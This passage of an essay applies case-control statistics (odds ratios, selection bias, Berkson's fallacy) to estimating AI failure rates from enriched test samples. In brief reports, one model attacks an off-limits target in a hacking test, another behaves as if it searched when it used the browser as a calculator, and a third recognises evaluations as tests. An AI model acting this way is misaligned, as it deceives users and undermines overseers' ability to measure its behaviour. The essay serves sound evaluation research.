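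The bounds also require the evaluator to know w, the share of real runs that resemble the test. In one hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits target 55.4% of the time. If one real agent run in 10,000 resembled that test, the base rate of such attacks could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 99.996%. If w is unknown, the test can't rule out any base rate p strictly between 0 and 1, because p falls within the bounds whenever w is smaller than both p and 1 − p, whatever the test found.

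### Tests that find no failures

If f is zero, the base rate can still be anywhere from 0 to 1 − w, because the sample gives no information about the untested part of the population. Suppose a different model has no failures in 3,000 long conversations. By the 3/n rule, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate in long conversations is 0.1%. If long conversations make up 10% of use, the upper limit on its base rate is 90.01%. Three million long conversations without a failure would lower that limit only to 90.00001%.

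The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low. It notes that bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

An assumption linking test results to real use could allow an estimate of the base rate if the test prompts closely resembled real prompts. Kaur checked this for AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning showed a similar gap. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary traffic. They might still resemble the requests of people who are trying to misuse a model, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests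 to compare them with.

### Whether the enriched rate is an upper limit

People often reply that the enriched rate is at least a worst case, because the evaluator picked situations in which the model was likely to fail, and the model should fail less often in ordinary use.

For regime-based selection, the enriched rate f is an upper limit on the base rate only if the untested regimes are, on average, no worse than the tested one. If the untested regimes fail at an average rate g, the base rate is wf + (1 − w)g, which is no greater than f exactly when g is no greater than f. Evaluators often have good reason to believe this condition holds, especially when they have chosen an extreme situation. But the test does not check it, and it is false in the earlier example of an evaluator who samples only conversations without X.

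New kinds of failure are particularly dangerous because nobody knows which conditions to test. Williams and colleagues describe a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them would not have targeted this behaviour, yet GPT-5.4 did it in 35.2 of every 100,000 production turns.

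A reported rate can also be too low for a known kind of failure. On OpenAI's benchmark of prompts that earlier models had failed on, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing, but graders flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 turns in production. The reported 0.0% was therefore not an upper limit on the production rate. This does not prove that the benchmark was easier than ordinary use, since no failures in 300 prompts, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%.

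The reply also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in the same situation in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This shows that the model can recognise the tests, but not that it behaves better in them. If it does behave better in tests, the measured f is too low, and the base rate could exceed the measured f even when every untested regime is safer.

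With outcome-based selection, the sample rate exceeds the base rate whenever failures are more likely than non-failures to enter the sample. The sample rate is then an upper limit on the base rate, but the evaluator sets that limit by choosing how many non-failures to include. Drawing 4,500 non-failures instead of 500 would lower it from 50% to 10% without any change in the model. The sample rate can also fall below the base rate. If the population contained 200,000 failures and the evaluator had found only 500, a sample of those 500 and 4,500 non-failures would have a failure rate of 10%, while the base rate would be 20%.

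### Whether it gives the order of magnitude

An enriched rate might still be used to estimate roughly how many failures to expect. Broadwater uses one this way, multiplying a model's average failure rate on 90 test prompts by the expected number of queries to get the expected number of incidents in deployment. The average comes from 9,000 replies per model and gives each prompt equal weight. The result is correct if users send those 90 prompts, or equally risky ones, in equal proportions.

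Suppose the average failure rate on the test prompts is 1% and the model receives a million queries. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 expected incidents. If only one query in a thousand resembles the test prompts, and the model never fails on the rest, the expected number is 10. Repeating each prompt more often would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would not show whether to expect 10 incidents or 10,000.

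To estimate the base rate to the right order of magnitude, an evaluator must know the enrichment factor to within about a factor of ten. A sample selected by outcome does not provide this, because the same 500 failures and 500 non-failures could be drawn from a population with a base rate of 0.05% or 5%. If the sample is instead drawn from one regime, and nearly all failures occur there, the base rate is about wf, where w is the regime's share of use and f is the failure rate within it. The enrichment factor is then about 1/w. An evaluator who does not know whether the regime makes up a hundredth or a millionth of use is therefore uncertain about the base rate by a factor of 10,000.

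Evaluators also cannot assume that a factor measured for one kind of failure applies to another. On the same OpenAI benchmark, GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In production, sexual content had the higher rate, with 110.2 flagged turns per 100,000 compared with 13.7 for violence. The benchmark rate was therefore about 1,200 times the production rate for violence and about 61 times for sexual content.

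## Why the association between a condition and failure can still be estimated

Selecting conversations by outcome makes the sample's failure rate uninformative, but random samples of failures and non-failures still show how common a condition is in each group. Those two proportions are enough to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the condition divided by the odds without it.

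### The sample as a two-by-two table

The sample of all 500 failures and 500 random non-failures from the invented population looks like this, with X meaning that the conversation is very long:

| | Failures | Non-failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Without X | 300 | 450 | 40% |

In the enriched sample, the odds of failure are 200 to 50, or 4, with X and 300 to 450, or 0.67, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6.0. In the full population the odds are far lower, at 200 to 99,800 with X and 300 to 899,700 without it, but their ratio is also 6.0.

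Enriched sampling badly distorts two better-known measures. The risk ratio, which is the failure rate with X divided by the rate without it, is 80%/40% = 2 in the sample and 6 in the population. The risk difference, which is the first rate minus the second, is 40 percentage points in the sample and 0.17 percentage points in the population. An evaluator who reported the sample figures would understate the risk ratio by a factor of three and overstate the risk difference by a factor of 240.

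Both errors depend on how many non-failures the evaluator draws.

| Non-failures drawn | Rate with X | Rate without X | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 40 points | 6.0 |
| 4,500 | 31% | 7% | 4.5 | 24 points | 6.0 |
| All 999,500 | 0.2% | 0.033% | 6.0 | 0.17 points | 6.0 |

### Why the sampling probabilities cancel

Suppose the population contains A failures and B non-failures with X, and C failures and D non-failures without X. As before, a is the sampling probability of a failure and b that of a non-failure. On average, the sample then contains aA and bB conversations with X, and aC and bD without it. Its odds ratio is

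(aA/bB) / (aC/bD) = (A/B) / (C/D).

Both sets of odds contain the factor a/b, so it disappears when we divide. The sample's risk ratio is

[aA/(aA + bB)] / [aC/(aC + bD)],

where a and b sit inside sums and do not cancel unless they are equal. If a is much larger than b, both fractions approach 1, which is why heavier enrichment pulls the risk ratio towards 1. The risk difference contains the same two fractions and has the same problem.

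The odds ratio can also be calculated down the columns of the table. The odds that a conversation is very long are 200 to 300 among failures and 50 to 450 among non-failures, which again gives a ratio of 6. This helps explain why the ratio can still be estimated from an enriched sample, since each column is a fair sample of its own group and the calculation doesn't use the relative size of the two groups.

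Didelez and colleagues note that odds ratios, and quantities calculated from them, are the only measures of association that do not depend on how common the outcome and the condition are. They also give an exact requirement for selection to leave the odds ratio unchanged. Among conversations alike in the other recorded respects, selection must be unrelated to the condition once we know the outcome, or unrelated to the outcome once we know the condition. Outcome-based selection can meet the requirement in the first way, and regime-based selection in the second. Under the same requirement, an evaluator can test whether there is any association when the outcome is a severity score instead of a yes or no.

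Finding only some of the failures does not bias the odds ratio if the ones found are typical. If reviewers had found a random 200 of the 500, about 80 would come from very long conversations and 120 would not, and the odds ratio would still be about 6. But if reviewers notice failures more readily in long conversations, a differs between the two rows and does not cancel.

### Several conditions at once

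Evaluators usually want to examine several conditions together, such as length, topic and whether the user disputes an answer. Logistic regression does this by assuming that

ln(odds of failure) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + …,

where Z and so on are further conditions. Each slope β is the logarithm of an odds ratio with the other conditions held fixed, so it measures a conditional association.

Outcome-based selection shifts the intercept β₀ by ln(a/b) and leaves the slopes unchanged. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a short proof that applies Bayes' rule to each combination of conditions. Selection multiplies the odds of failure by a/b for all values of X and Z, so it adds the same constant to the log-odds for every combination.

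In the invented example, a/b is 1,999, so the shift is about 7.6. The intercept is ln(300/899,700) = −8.0 in the population and ln(300/450) = −0.4 in the sample. The slope for X is ln 6, or about 1.79, in both the population and the sample. An evaluator who knows a/b can subtract the shift from the sample intercept to get the population intercept.

Ross Prentice and Ronald Pyke showed in 1979 that an investigator can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if the sample were representative. This was not obvious, because the regression describes the chance of disease given a person's characteristics, while a case-control study selects people by whether they have the disease. *Linear Model and Extensions* credits Kagan with showing in 2001 that the logistic form is the only one that can be fitted this way.

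The same textbook reanalyses a Canadian case-control study of immune-system genes and Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. One gene variable has a slope of 0.92, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5. The intercept of −2.40 converts to an 8% probability of Crohn's disease for someone with a zero on every variable, but that figure depends on the number of patients in the study as well as the frequency of the disease.

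The proof requires that selection depend only on the outcome and that the logistic equation be correct. The equation cannot be wrong when there is a single yes-or-no condition, because it then has two coefficients to describe two failure rates, but it can be wrong when there are more conditions or when a condition is measured on a scale.

Suppose the 900,000 conversations without X consist of 450,000 short ones and 450,000 medium ones, with 150 failures in each group. The failure rate is then the same for short and medium conversations and jumps for very long ones. An evaluator who codes length as 0, 1 and 2 and fits a single slope assumes that each step multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount. That model gives an odds ratio per step of 2.6 when fitted to the whole population and 2.2 when fitted to the sample of 500 failures and 500 non-failures. Neither matches the real pattern.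 They differ because the best-fitting line through a curved relationship depends on how many points lie in each part of it, and selection changes those numbers, so the gap is not sampling error. Giving very long conversations their own coefficient restores the odds ratio of 6 in both the population and the sample.

When a logistic model is wrong, its slopes converge to different values as the ratio of cases to controls changes. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) attributes this general result to Xie and Manski (1989). The paper, which concerns markers such as blood tests for pancreatic cancer, considers wrong models common in practice. According to *Surprise sampling* (2020), Fithian and Hastie proposed a remedy in 2014 that makes a unit's chance of selection depend on its outcome, its characteristics and a preliminary estimate of the model. An evaluator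 without such a design can still refit the regression with different numbers of non-failures. If the slopes shift by more than chance would explain, the model is probably wrong.

### From an odds ratio to a risk ratio

Most readers want to know how many times as likely failure is with a condition, which is a risk ratio. In 1951 Cornfield also showed that for a rare disease the odds ratio is a good approximation to it. Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, later set out the argument in a few lines. Translated to the invented example, it starts from the facts that X is present in 40% of failures and 10% of non-failures. If the base rate is p, the risk ratio is

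(0.4/0.6) × [0.6p + 0.9(1 − p)] / [0.4p + 0.1(1 − p)].

When p is close to zero, the terms containing p almost vanish and the second factor is approximately 0.9/0.1. The risk ratio is then approximately (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6, which is the odds ratio.

| Base rate | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 2.0 |

In the population with a 5% base rate, which would yield the same sample, 17.4% of long conversations fail and 3.4% of the others do, so calling failure six times as likely in long conversations would be a modest exaggeration. At a base rate of 50%, the risk ratio is 2, the same figure we calculated naively from the sample. An evaluator who doesn't know the base rate can conclude only that the risk ratio is between 1 and 6.

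Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, answered a reader who doubted the approximation by writing the relationship as

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁),

where p₁ is the risk with the condition and p₀ the risk without it. In their example the risks are 2.5% and 1%, so the risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio about 2.54. Their formula also makes clear that failures must be rare in each group being compared. A low base rate overall is not enough. Suppose some unusual condition occurs in only 100 of the million conversations, and 40 of those fail. The base rate is still 0.05%, but the risk ratio is about 870 and the odds ratio about 1,450. Evaluators look for precisely such conditions, so they should not assume that a rare failure is rare everywhere.

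The risk difference cannot be calculated from the risk ratio alone, even when the ratio is well approximated. The difference is 0.17 percentage points in the population with the 0.05% base rate and 14 points in the one with the 5% base rate. A developer who knows only that long conversations are several times as risky therefore cannot work out how many failures a limit on length might prevent.

Cornfield also tabulated 14 case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer. Lung cancer patients made up between 14% and 71% of the participants, depending on how many controls the investigators recruited. All 14 studies found higher odds of lung cancer among smokers, with estimated odds ratios from 1.2 to 36.4. The cancellation removes the effect of the patient share on the odds ratio, but estimates can still vary because of chance and differences between the studies in whom they recruited and how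 they defined a smoker.

### Choosing the comparison group

The comparison group can be drawn from non-failures or in other ways, and the choice changes what the odds ratio estimates. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, illustrates this with a hypothetical 40,000 people followed for ten years, half of them exposed to a hazard. Disease develops in 6,000 of the exposed and 3,000 of the unexposed, so the true risk ratio is 2.00. Drawing controls from people still healthy at the end gives an odds ratio of 2.43. Drawing them from everyone present at the start gives 2.00, and drawing them in proportion to the time each person spent at risk gives 2.18.

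The second method suits AI evaluators who have a complete log. They can compare the known failures with a random draw from all conversations, including any failures that happen to turn up in it. This group shows the odds of X in the whole population, (A + B)/(C + D), and dividing the odds of X among failures by that gives

(A/C) / [(A + B)/(C + D)] = [A/(A + B)] / [C/(C + D)],

which is the risk ratio exactly. In the population with a 5% base rate, 500 random conversations would include about 57.5 long ones and 442.5 others. The calculation (200/300)/(57.5/442.5) gives 5.1, the correct risk ratio. Epidemiologists call this a case-base study, and as *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* explains, it does not require the disease to be rare. It has a practical attraction too, since nobody needs to grade the comparison conversations.

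Sampling by time at risk corresponds to drawing comparison turns instead of comparison conversations. In Pearce's example everybody's follow-up ends at ten years, so the three methods would nearly agree if the disease were rare. Conversations vary much more in length. Suppose the very long ones average 55 turns and the others 5, which gives the ten million turns of the invented month. Then 55% of turns belong to long conversations, and a random draw of 500 turns would contain 275 from long conversations and 225 from others. Dividing the ratio of long to other conversations among the failures by the same ratio among these turns gives (200/300)/(275/225), or about 0.55. A long conversation is six times as likely to contain a failure, yet the model starts failing only about half as often per turn in long conversations. An evaluator needs to decide which of these two measures matters before choosing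 a comparison group.

### The gain in precision

The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four cells:

√(1/200 + 1/300 + 1/50 + 1/450) = 0.17.

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 8.5. A representative sample would need about 270,000 conversations for the same precision, because it would contain so few failures. The enriched sample needs only 1,000 labelled conversations, not counting the work of finding the 500 failures.

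The precision of an odds ratio depends most on the smallest count in the two-by-two table. Cornfield works through a study of physicians, 63 with lung cancer and 43 controls, in which the odds ratio for smoking is 6.9. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.6 to 34, mainly because only three of the physicians with lung cancer were non-smokers.

In the invented sample, the 50 non-failures with X contribute most of the error, so adding non-failures helps at first.

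| Non-failures per failure | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 8.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 to 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 to 7.2 |
| All of them | 5.0 to 7.2 |

Using all 999,500 non-failures instead of 100 per failure barely changes the interval, because the 500 failures now limit the precision. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) derives the general result that the information in such data grows with the number of rare cases, and that discarding most of the non-failures may not reduce statistical efficiency.

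A common rule in epidemiology is to stop at four controls per case. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* reports that a fifth control adds only 4% to efficiency, but makes an exception when fewer than 10% of controls have the exposure. In the invented example, about 10% of non-failures have X, and X is strongly associated with failure, so a fifth non-failure per failure would add about 9% to efficiency. The rule also assumes a significance level of 5%. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, find that researchers who test thousands of associations at much stricter levels gain more from extra controls. The same applies to an evaluator who screens thousands of possible conditions for a link with failure.

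### Sampling by regime

Selecting conversations by regime preserves both the odds ratio and the failure rate within each sampled regime. For example, if an evaluator draws 5,000 conversations at random from the long ones and 5,000 from the rest, the failure rate in each sample estimates the rate in the group it was drawn from.

| | Conversations drawn | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
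| With X | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Without X | 5,000 | 1.7 | 0.033% |

The evaluator can therefore use the sample to estimate the risk ratio of 6, the risk difference of 0.17 points and the odds ratio. The evaluator can also estimate how the failure rate varies within a regime, for example between long conversations in which the user does and does not dispute an answer. These comparisons should keep the regimes separate, because the half-and-half mix exists only in the sample.

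The weakness of this design is that it yields few failures. About 19% of such samples would contain no failures among the conversations without X, which leaves the risk ratio undefined. Even if the counts came out exactly as expected, the 95% interval for the risk ratio would run from roughly 1.2 to 31, although the evaluator had graded ten times as many conversations as in the outcome-based sample. Matching that sample's precision would take about 230,000 conversations, only slightly fewer than a representative sample needs. Regime-based selection is useful when the chosen regimes are risky enough to produce many failures. But failures are then no longer rare, so the evaluator should report risk ratios or risk differences, not an odds ratio that readers will mistake for a risk ratio.

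### Association and cause

A condition may not cause failure even if the association between them is estimated accurately. Suppose 60% of the very long conversations concern a personal crisis, compared with 10% of the others. Then 60,000 very long conversations and 90,000 others are about a crisis. If the model fails in one in 300 of these, whatever their length, and never fails elsewhere, there will be 200 failures in very long conversations and 300 in the others. These are the numbers we started with, even though length has no effect on failure here. A developer who capped conversation length might prevent no failures, because users could continue discussing their crises in a new window.

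Statisticians call the topic a confounder here because it is related to both the condition and the outcome. Confounding can reverse an association. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a comparison of two kidney stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a small puncture in 83%. But surgery did better for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors used it on 77% of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and on only 24% of those with small ones.

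If the evaluator has recorded the topic, they can detect the problem in the enriched sample. The sampled conversations about a crisis would include 200 failures and about 30 non-failures with X, and 300 failures and about 45 non-failures without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1. Conversations on other topics contain no failures, so they contribute nothing to the estimate.

Another approach is to match each failure with a non-failure on the same topic. Didelez and colleagues show that the analysis must then also adjust for the matching variable, because selection now depends on it as well as on the outcome. In their example, a study of hormone therapy and brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain, the investigators matched controls to patients by age. They could still estimate the association with hormone therapy, with an odds ratio of about 2.1 for oestrogen, but not the association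 with age. Evaluators should therefore not match on any condition they want to study.

Researchers often check for confounding by seeing whether adjustment changes the odds ratio. Pearce warns that when the outcome is common, the odds ratio can change without any confounding. In his example, equal numbers of men and women are exposed, so sex is not a confounder, but adjusting for it moves the odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50. The size of this problem depends on how common the outcome is in the population rather than in the sample, so it is negligible for rare failures even in a heavily enriched sample. Pearce adds that some colleagues wrongly expect it to be serious in every case-control study, because about half the participants are cases.

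Cornfield and colleagues offered a partial answer in 1959 for confounders that nobody recorded. Critics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, had suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. As Milo Schield recounts in a collection of material on Cornfield, they replied that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name one. Similarly, a hidden trait that fully explained a risk ratio of 6 would have to be at least six times as common in long conversations as in others. The crisis topic barely meets this requirement, at 60% of long conversations and 10% of others. The argument is much weaker for a risk ratio of 1.5, which many ordinary differences between users could produce.

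An evaluator can also mistake an effect of failure for its cause. A conversation may become long because the model failed and the user spent forty turns arguing about it. The evaluator can reduce this risk by recording the conversation's length at the moment of failure and comparing it with the length of other conversations at a similar point.

Random assignment deals with both confounders and reverse causation. An evaluator could randomly place each request in a set after either a short or a long conversation history. Any difference in failure rates beyond chance would then be an effect of the history, at least for those requests and histories. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on fictitious résumés. The odds of a callback were 1.55 times as high with the white-sounding names. Differences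 in qualifications cannot easily explain this, because the names were assigned at random.

The causal conclusion applies only to what the evaluator assigned. *Linear Model and Extensions* analyses a study that randomly assigned emails encouraging a flu shot. The analysis leaves out whether each patient had the shot, because patients who chose to have one may differ from those who did not. Similarly, if a company randomly shows some users a suggestion to start a new conversation, it has randomised the suggestion but not the length of the conversation.

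Evaluators can also combine random assignment with outcome-based selection. Suppose a company applies a new safeguard to a random half of its million conversations. Reviewers, who are equally good at finding failures in both halves, find 100 failures with the safeguard and 400 without it. A random sample of 500 non-failures would contain about 250 from each half. The odds ratio is then (100/250)/(400/250) = 0.25. If failures are rare, the safeguard prevented about three-quarters of the failures that would otherwise have occurred in its half of the conversations.

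## When selection distorts the association too

The safeguard calculation assumed that reviewers were equally good at finding failures in both halves of the traffic. If they were not, the odds ratio could be wrong. Selection does not distort the odds ratio if, among units with the same outcome and the same values of the covariates the evaluator adjusts for, the chance of selection does not depend on the condition under study.

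### The size of the distortion

Let s(X, failure) be the sampling probability of a failure with X, and likewise for the other three combinations. Selection multiplies each cell of the two-by-two table by its own sampling probability, so

sample odds ratio = true odds ratio × [s(X, failure) × s(no X, no failure)] / [s(no X, failure) × s(X, no failure)].

Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) call the last factor the selection bias odds ratio in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*. This ratio equals 1 when selection depends only on the outcome.

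In the invented population, the true odds ratio for very long conversations is 6. Suppose reviewers find every failure in those conversations but only a quarter of the failures in the rest, perhaps because people who have spent hours with a chatbot are more likely to complain about it. The reviewers then draw 500 non-failures at random.

| | Failures in the population | Failures found | Non-failures drawn |
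|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Without X | 300 | 75 | 450 |

The sample odds ratio is (200/75)/(50/450) = 24, four times the true value. If the reviewers had instead found a quarter of the failures in very long conversations and all the failures in other conversations, the sample odds ratio would be 1.5.

Selection can depend on the condition without distorting the odds ratio, provided it does so in the same proportion for failures and non-failures. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) make this their main assumption about selection in *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling*. The stricter requirement from Didelez and colleagues also guarantees the same odds ratio among the units left out of the sample, which an evaluator seldom needs. For example, if reviewers find all the failures in very long conversations but only half of those in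 other conversations, an evaluator who knows this can also sample non-failures from the other conversations at half the rate. The sample would then contain 200 failures and about 100 non-failures from very long conversations, and 150 failures and about 450 non-failures from the others, so the odds ratio would again be 6.

Quite unequal selection can therefore have a small net effect. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* works through a hypothetical database that includes 70% of the hospital patients who died and 40% of those who survived, but only 40% of the patients outside hospital who died and 20% of those who survived. The selection factor is (0.7 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.88, which lowers the odds ratio for death, comparing patients in hospital with those outside, only from 0.375 to 0.33. This makes hospital look slightly more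 protective, but the same selection raises the risk ratio from 0.75 to 0.81, which makes it look less protective.

### Testing assumptions about missed failures

Evaluators rarely know what share of failures they have missed, let alone how that share varies with the condition. They can still calculate how much the chance of finding a failure would have to vary to change their conclusion. If the non-failures are a random draw, an observed odds ratio of 6 could arise without any real association only if reviewers were six times as likely to find a failure when it occurred in a very long conversation as when it occurred in another one.

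Bokern and colleagues used a fuller version of this method to study whether the type of inhaler used by people with chronic lung disease affected their risk of dying from COVID-19. Among 240 hospital patients, the odds ratio for death comparing steroid inhalers with another kind was 1.07. But overstretched hospitals had not admitted everyone who was severely ill. Death records covered the people who died elsewhere, but nobody had counted those who recovered at home. The researchers therefore tried different assumptions about the odds of death outside hospital. If those odds matched the hospital figures, the corrected odds ratio was still 1.07. If, for steroid users only, they were twice as high, it was 1.28, and if they were half as high, it was 0.81. Every confidence interval included 1, but the study was so small that the intervals were wide even before the correction.

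Sometimes researchers have complete data and can check directly how much selection distorted an association. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* reports an odds ratio of 0.76 between smoking and having had a bowel examination among people who agreed to have their health records linked. The odds ratio in the full data was 0.69, so selection distorted the association only slightly.

An AI evaluator can measure part of the problem by hiding long and short conversations with known failures among those under review and counting how many of each the reviewers find. This doesn't measure which failures users report, so an evaluator who relies on user complaints to find failures also has to search conversations that nobody complained about, with equal effort for long and short ones.

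### Berkson's hospital

Selection can also produce an association between two unrelated things. Berkson described the classic case in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) recounts his point that two diseases that are independent in the general population can be associated among hospital patients.

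*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains this with gallbladder inflammation and diabetes. Either disease can put someone in hospital. A hospital patient with a healthy gallbladder is therefore more likely to have been admitted for severe diabetes, while many patients with gallbladder disease have only mild diabetes. People with mild diabetes and healthy gallbladders are mostly at home, where a hospital study misses them. So in the hospital's records, gallbladder inflammation seems to be associated with milder diabetes.

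The effect can be large. Suppose each disease affects 10% of a population of 100,000, independently of the other, and each has a 20% chance of putting a person in hospital. Someone with both then has a 36% chance of admission. One percent of people with neither disease are in hospital for other reasons.

| | People | Chance of admission | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 36% | 360 |
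| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 1% | 810 |

In the population, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 17% of diabetics have it, compared with 69% of other patients, an odds ratio of 0.09. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* notes that people with several diseases are over-represented in hospitals. They are over-represented here too, but the shortage of people with neither disease has a larger effect on the association.

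A company's review queue can work the same way as this hospital. Suppose users report half of all failures, whatever the length of the conversation. Staff also review a random 10% of very long conversations, because these are expensive to run, and a random 0.1% of the rest. The queue will contain about 110 failures and 9,980 non-failures among very long conversations, and about 150 failures and 900 non-failures among the others. The odds ratio is 0.07, so very long conversations would look far safer than others when they are six times as risky. The company can avoid this by recording why each conversation entered the queue. It can then compare only the user-reported failures, about 100 in very long conversations and 150 in others, with a random sample of all non-failures, which gives an odds ratio of 6 again.

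### Selection as part of a graph

Didelez and colleagues use a graph to check whether a way of collecting data meets the selection condition, which is not always obvious. The graph has a node for each variable, arrows for the ways in which one variable may depend on another, and an extra node for whether a unit enters the sample. If failure is the only variable with an arrow into the selection node, selection does not distort the odds ratio. If the condition being studied also has an arrow into that node, looking only at the sampled units usually changes the association between the condition and failure. The same can happen if the arrows from the condition reach the selection node through other variables.

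For more complicated graphs, researchers can use a mechanical test to check whether selection is unrelated to the condition once the outcome and covariates are known. They keep only the condition, the outcome, the covariates, the selection node and everything upstream of these. Then they join any two variables that point to the same third variable, and erase all the arrowheads. If every path from the condition to the selection node now passes through the outcome or a covariate, selection does not distort the odds ratio given those covariates.

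One of their examples concerns studies of how smoking affects the time it takes to conceive. Researchers might recruit women who became pregnant during a certain period. The women who took longer must have started trying earlier, when smoking may have been more common. Smoking and slow conception would then be associated in the sample even if smoking had no effect. Adjusting for the date each woman started trying can solve this, because among women with the same start date and time to pregnancy, recruitment should not depend on smoking. The researchers also have to assume that the start date does not predict the time to pregnancy after they adjust for other relevant factors.

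An evaluator who collects failures by the month they were reported can make the same mistake. Failures that take longer to notice began earlier, perhaps under an older version of the model or before the company added some feature. The evaluator should record when each conversation started and which version of the model produced it.

This remedy works only if someone recorded the right variable. Persistent users might have longer conversations, provoke more failures and file more reports, but a log is unlikely to contain a measure of persistence. Li and colleagues show that one can still estimate the odds ratio with two recorded stand-ins for the hidden factor. The first stand-in must have no direct effect on failure or selection, and the condition must have no direct effect on the second. Finding two such variables and defending these assumptions would be hard in most AI logs.

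### Comparing models on prompts that one of them failed

Evaluators often use enriched prompts to compare models, in which case the condition under study is which model wrote the reply. If the prompts were chosen because one of the models failed them, selection depends on that model's outcomes but not on the other's, which violates the selection condition.

Suppose models A and B are equally safe. Each fails half the time on the 1% of prompts that are hard for it and 0.1% of the time on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%. A prompt that is hard for A is no more likely than any other to be hard for B.

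An evaluator runs A once on a large set of prompts and keeps those on which it failed. By Bayes' rule, about 83% of these (0.5/0.599) are hard for A. When A answers them again, it fails 0.83 × 50% + 0.17 × 0.1%, or about 42% of the time. B fails on about 0.6% of them, because which prompts are hard for A is unrelated to which are hard for B. B therefore appears to be 70 times as safe as A. If B were A's successor, its developer might believe that new training had eliminated almost 99% of failures when the training had only changed which prompts cause them.

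Asking A to answer the prompts again removes some of the bias, since A's original replies were all failures. The rest remains because these are still prompts that A tends to handle badly.

The size of the gap depends on how many hard prompts the models share. If half of A's hard prompts were also hard for B, B would fail on about 21% of the selected prompts. If all were, both models would fail on 42%. Real models seem to fall between these extremes. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions and found that correctness on individual questions correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between each pair of models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined 1,348 models on 5,761 questions and found that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different questions. Some models,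 for instance, do better on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No".

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding test sets with each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that were easy to answer from that model's internal representation of the text. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did much worse than they otherwise would have. Even excluding those cases, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter.

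Attacks show a similar pattern. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on that generation but 1% to 8% of the time on others. Leaderboards can have the same bias. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested more than 50 models on grammar questions they had selected to be difficult for current frontier models. A later model could outscore those models partly because the questions weren't selected to be difficult for it.

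OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the GPT-6 Astra system card. One test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which automated attackers wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refuses more of them than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol do. OpenAI describes the earlier models' lower scores as expected, because the attacks targeted earlier models, and warns that those scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

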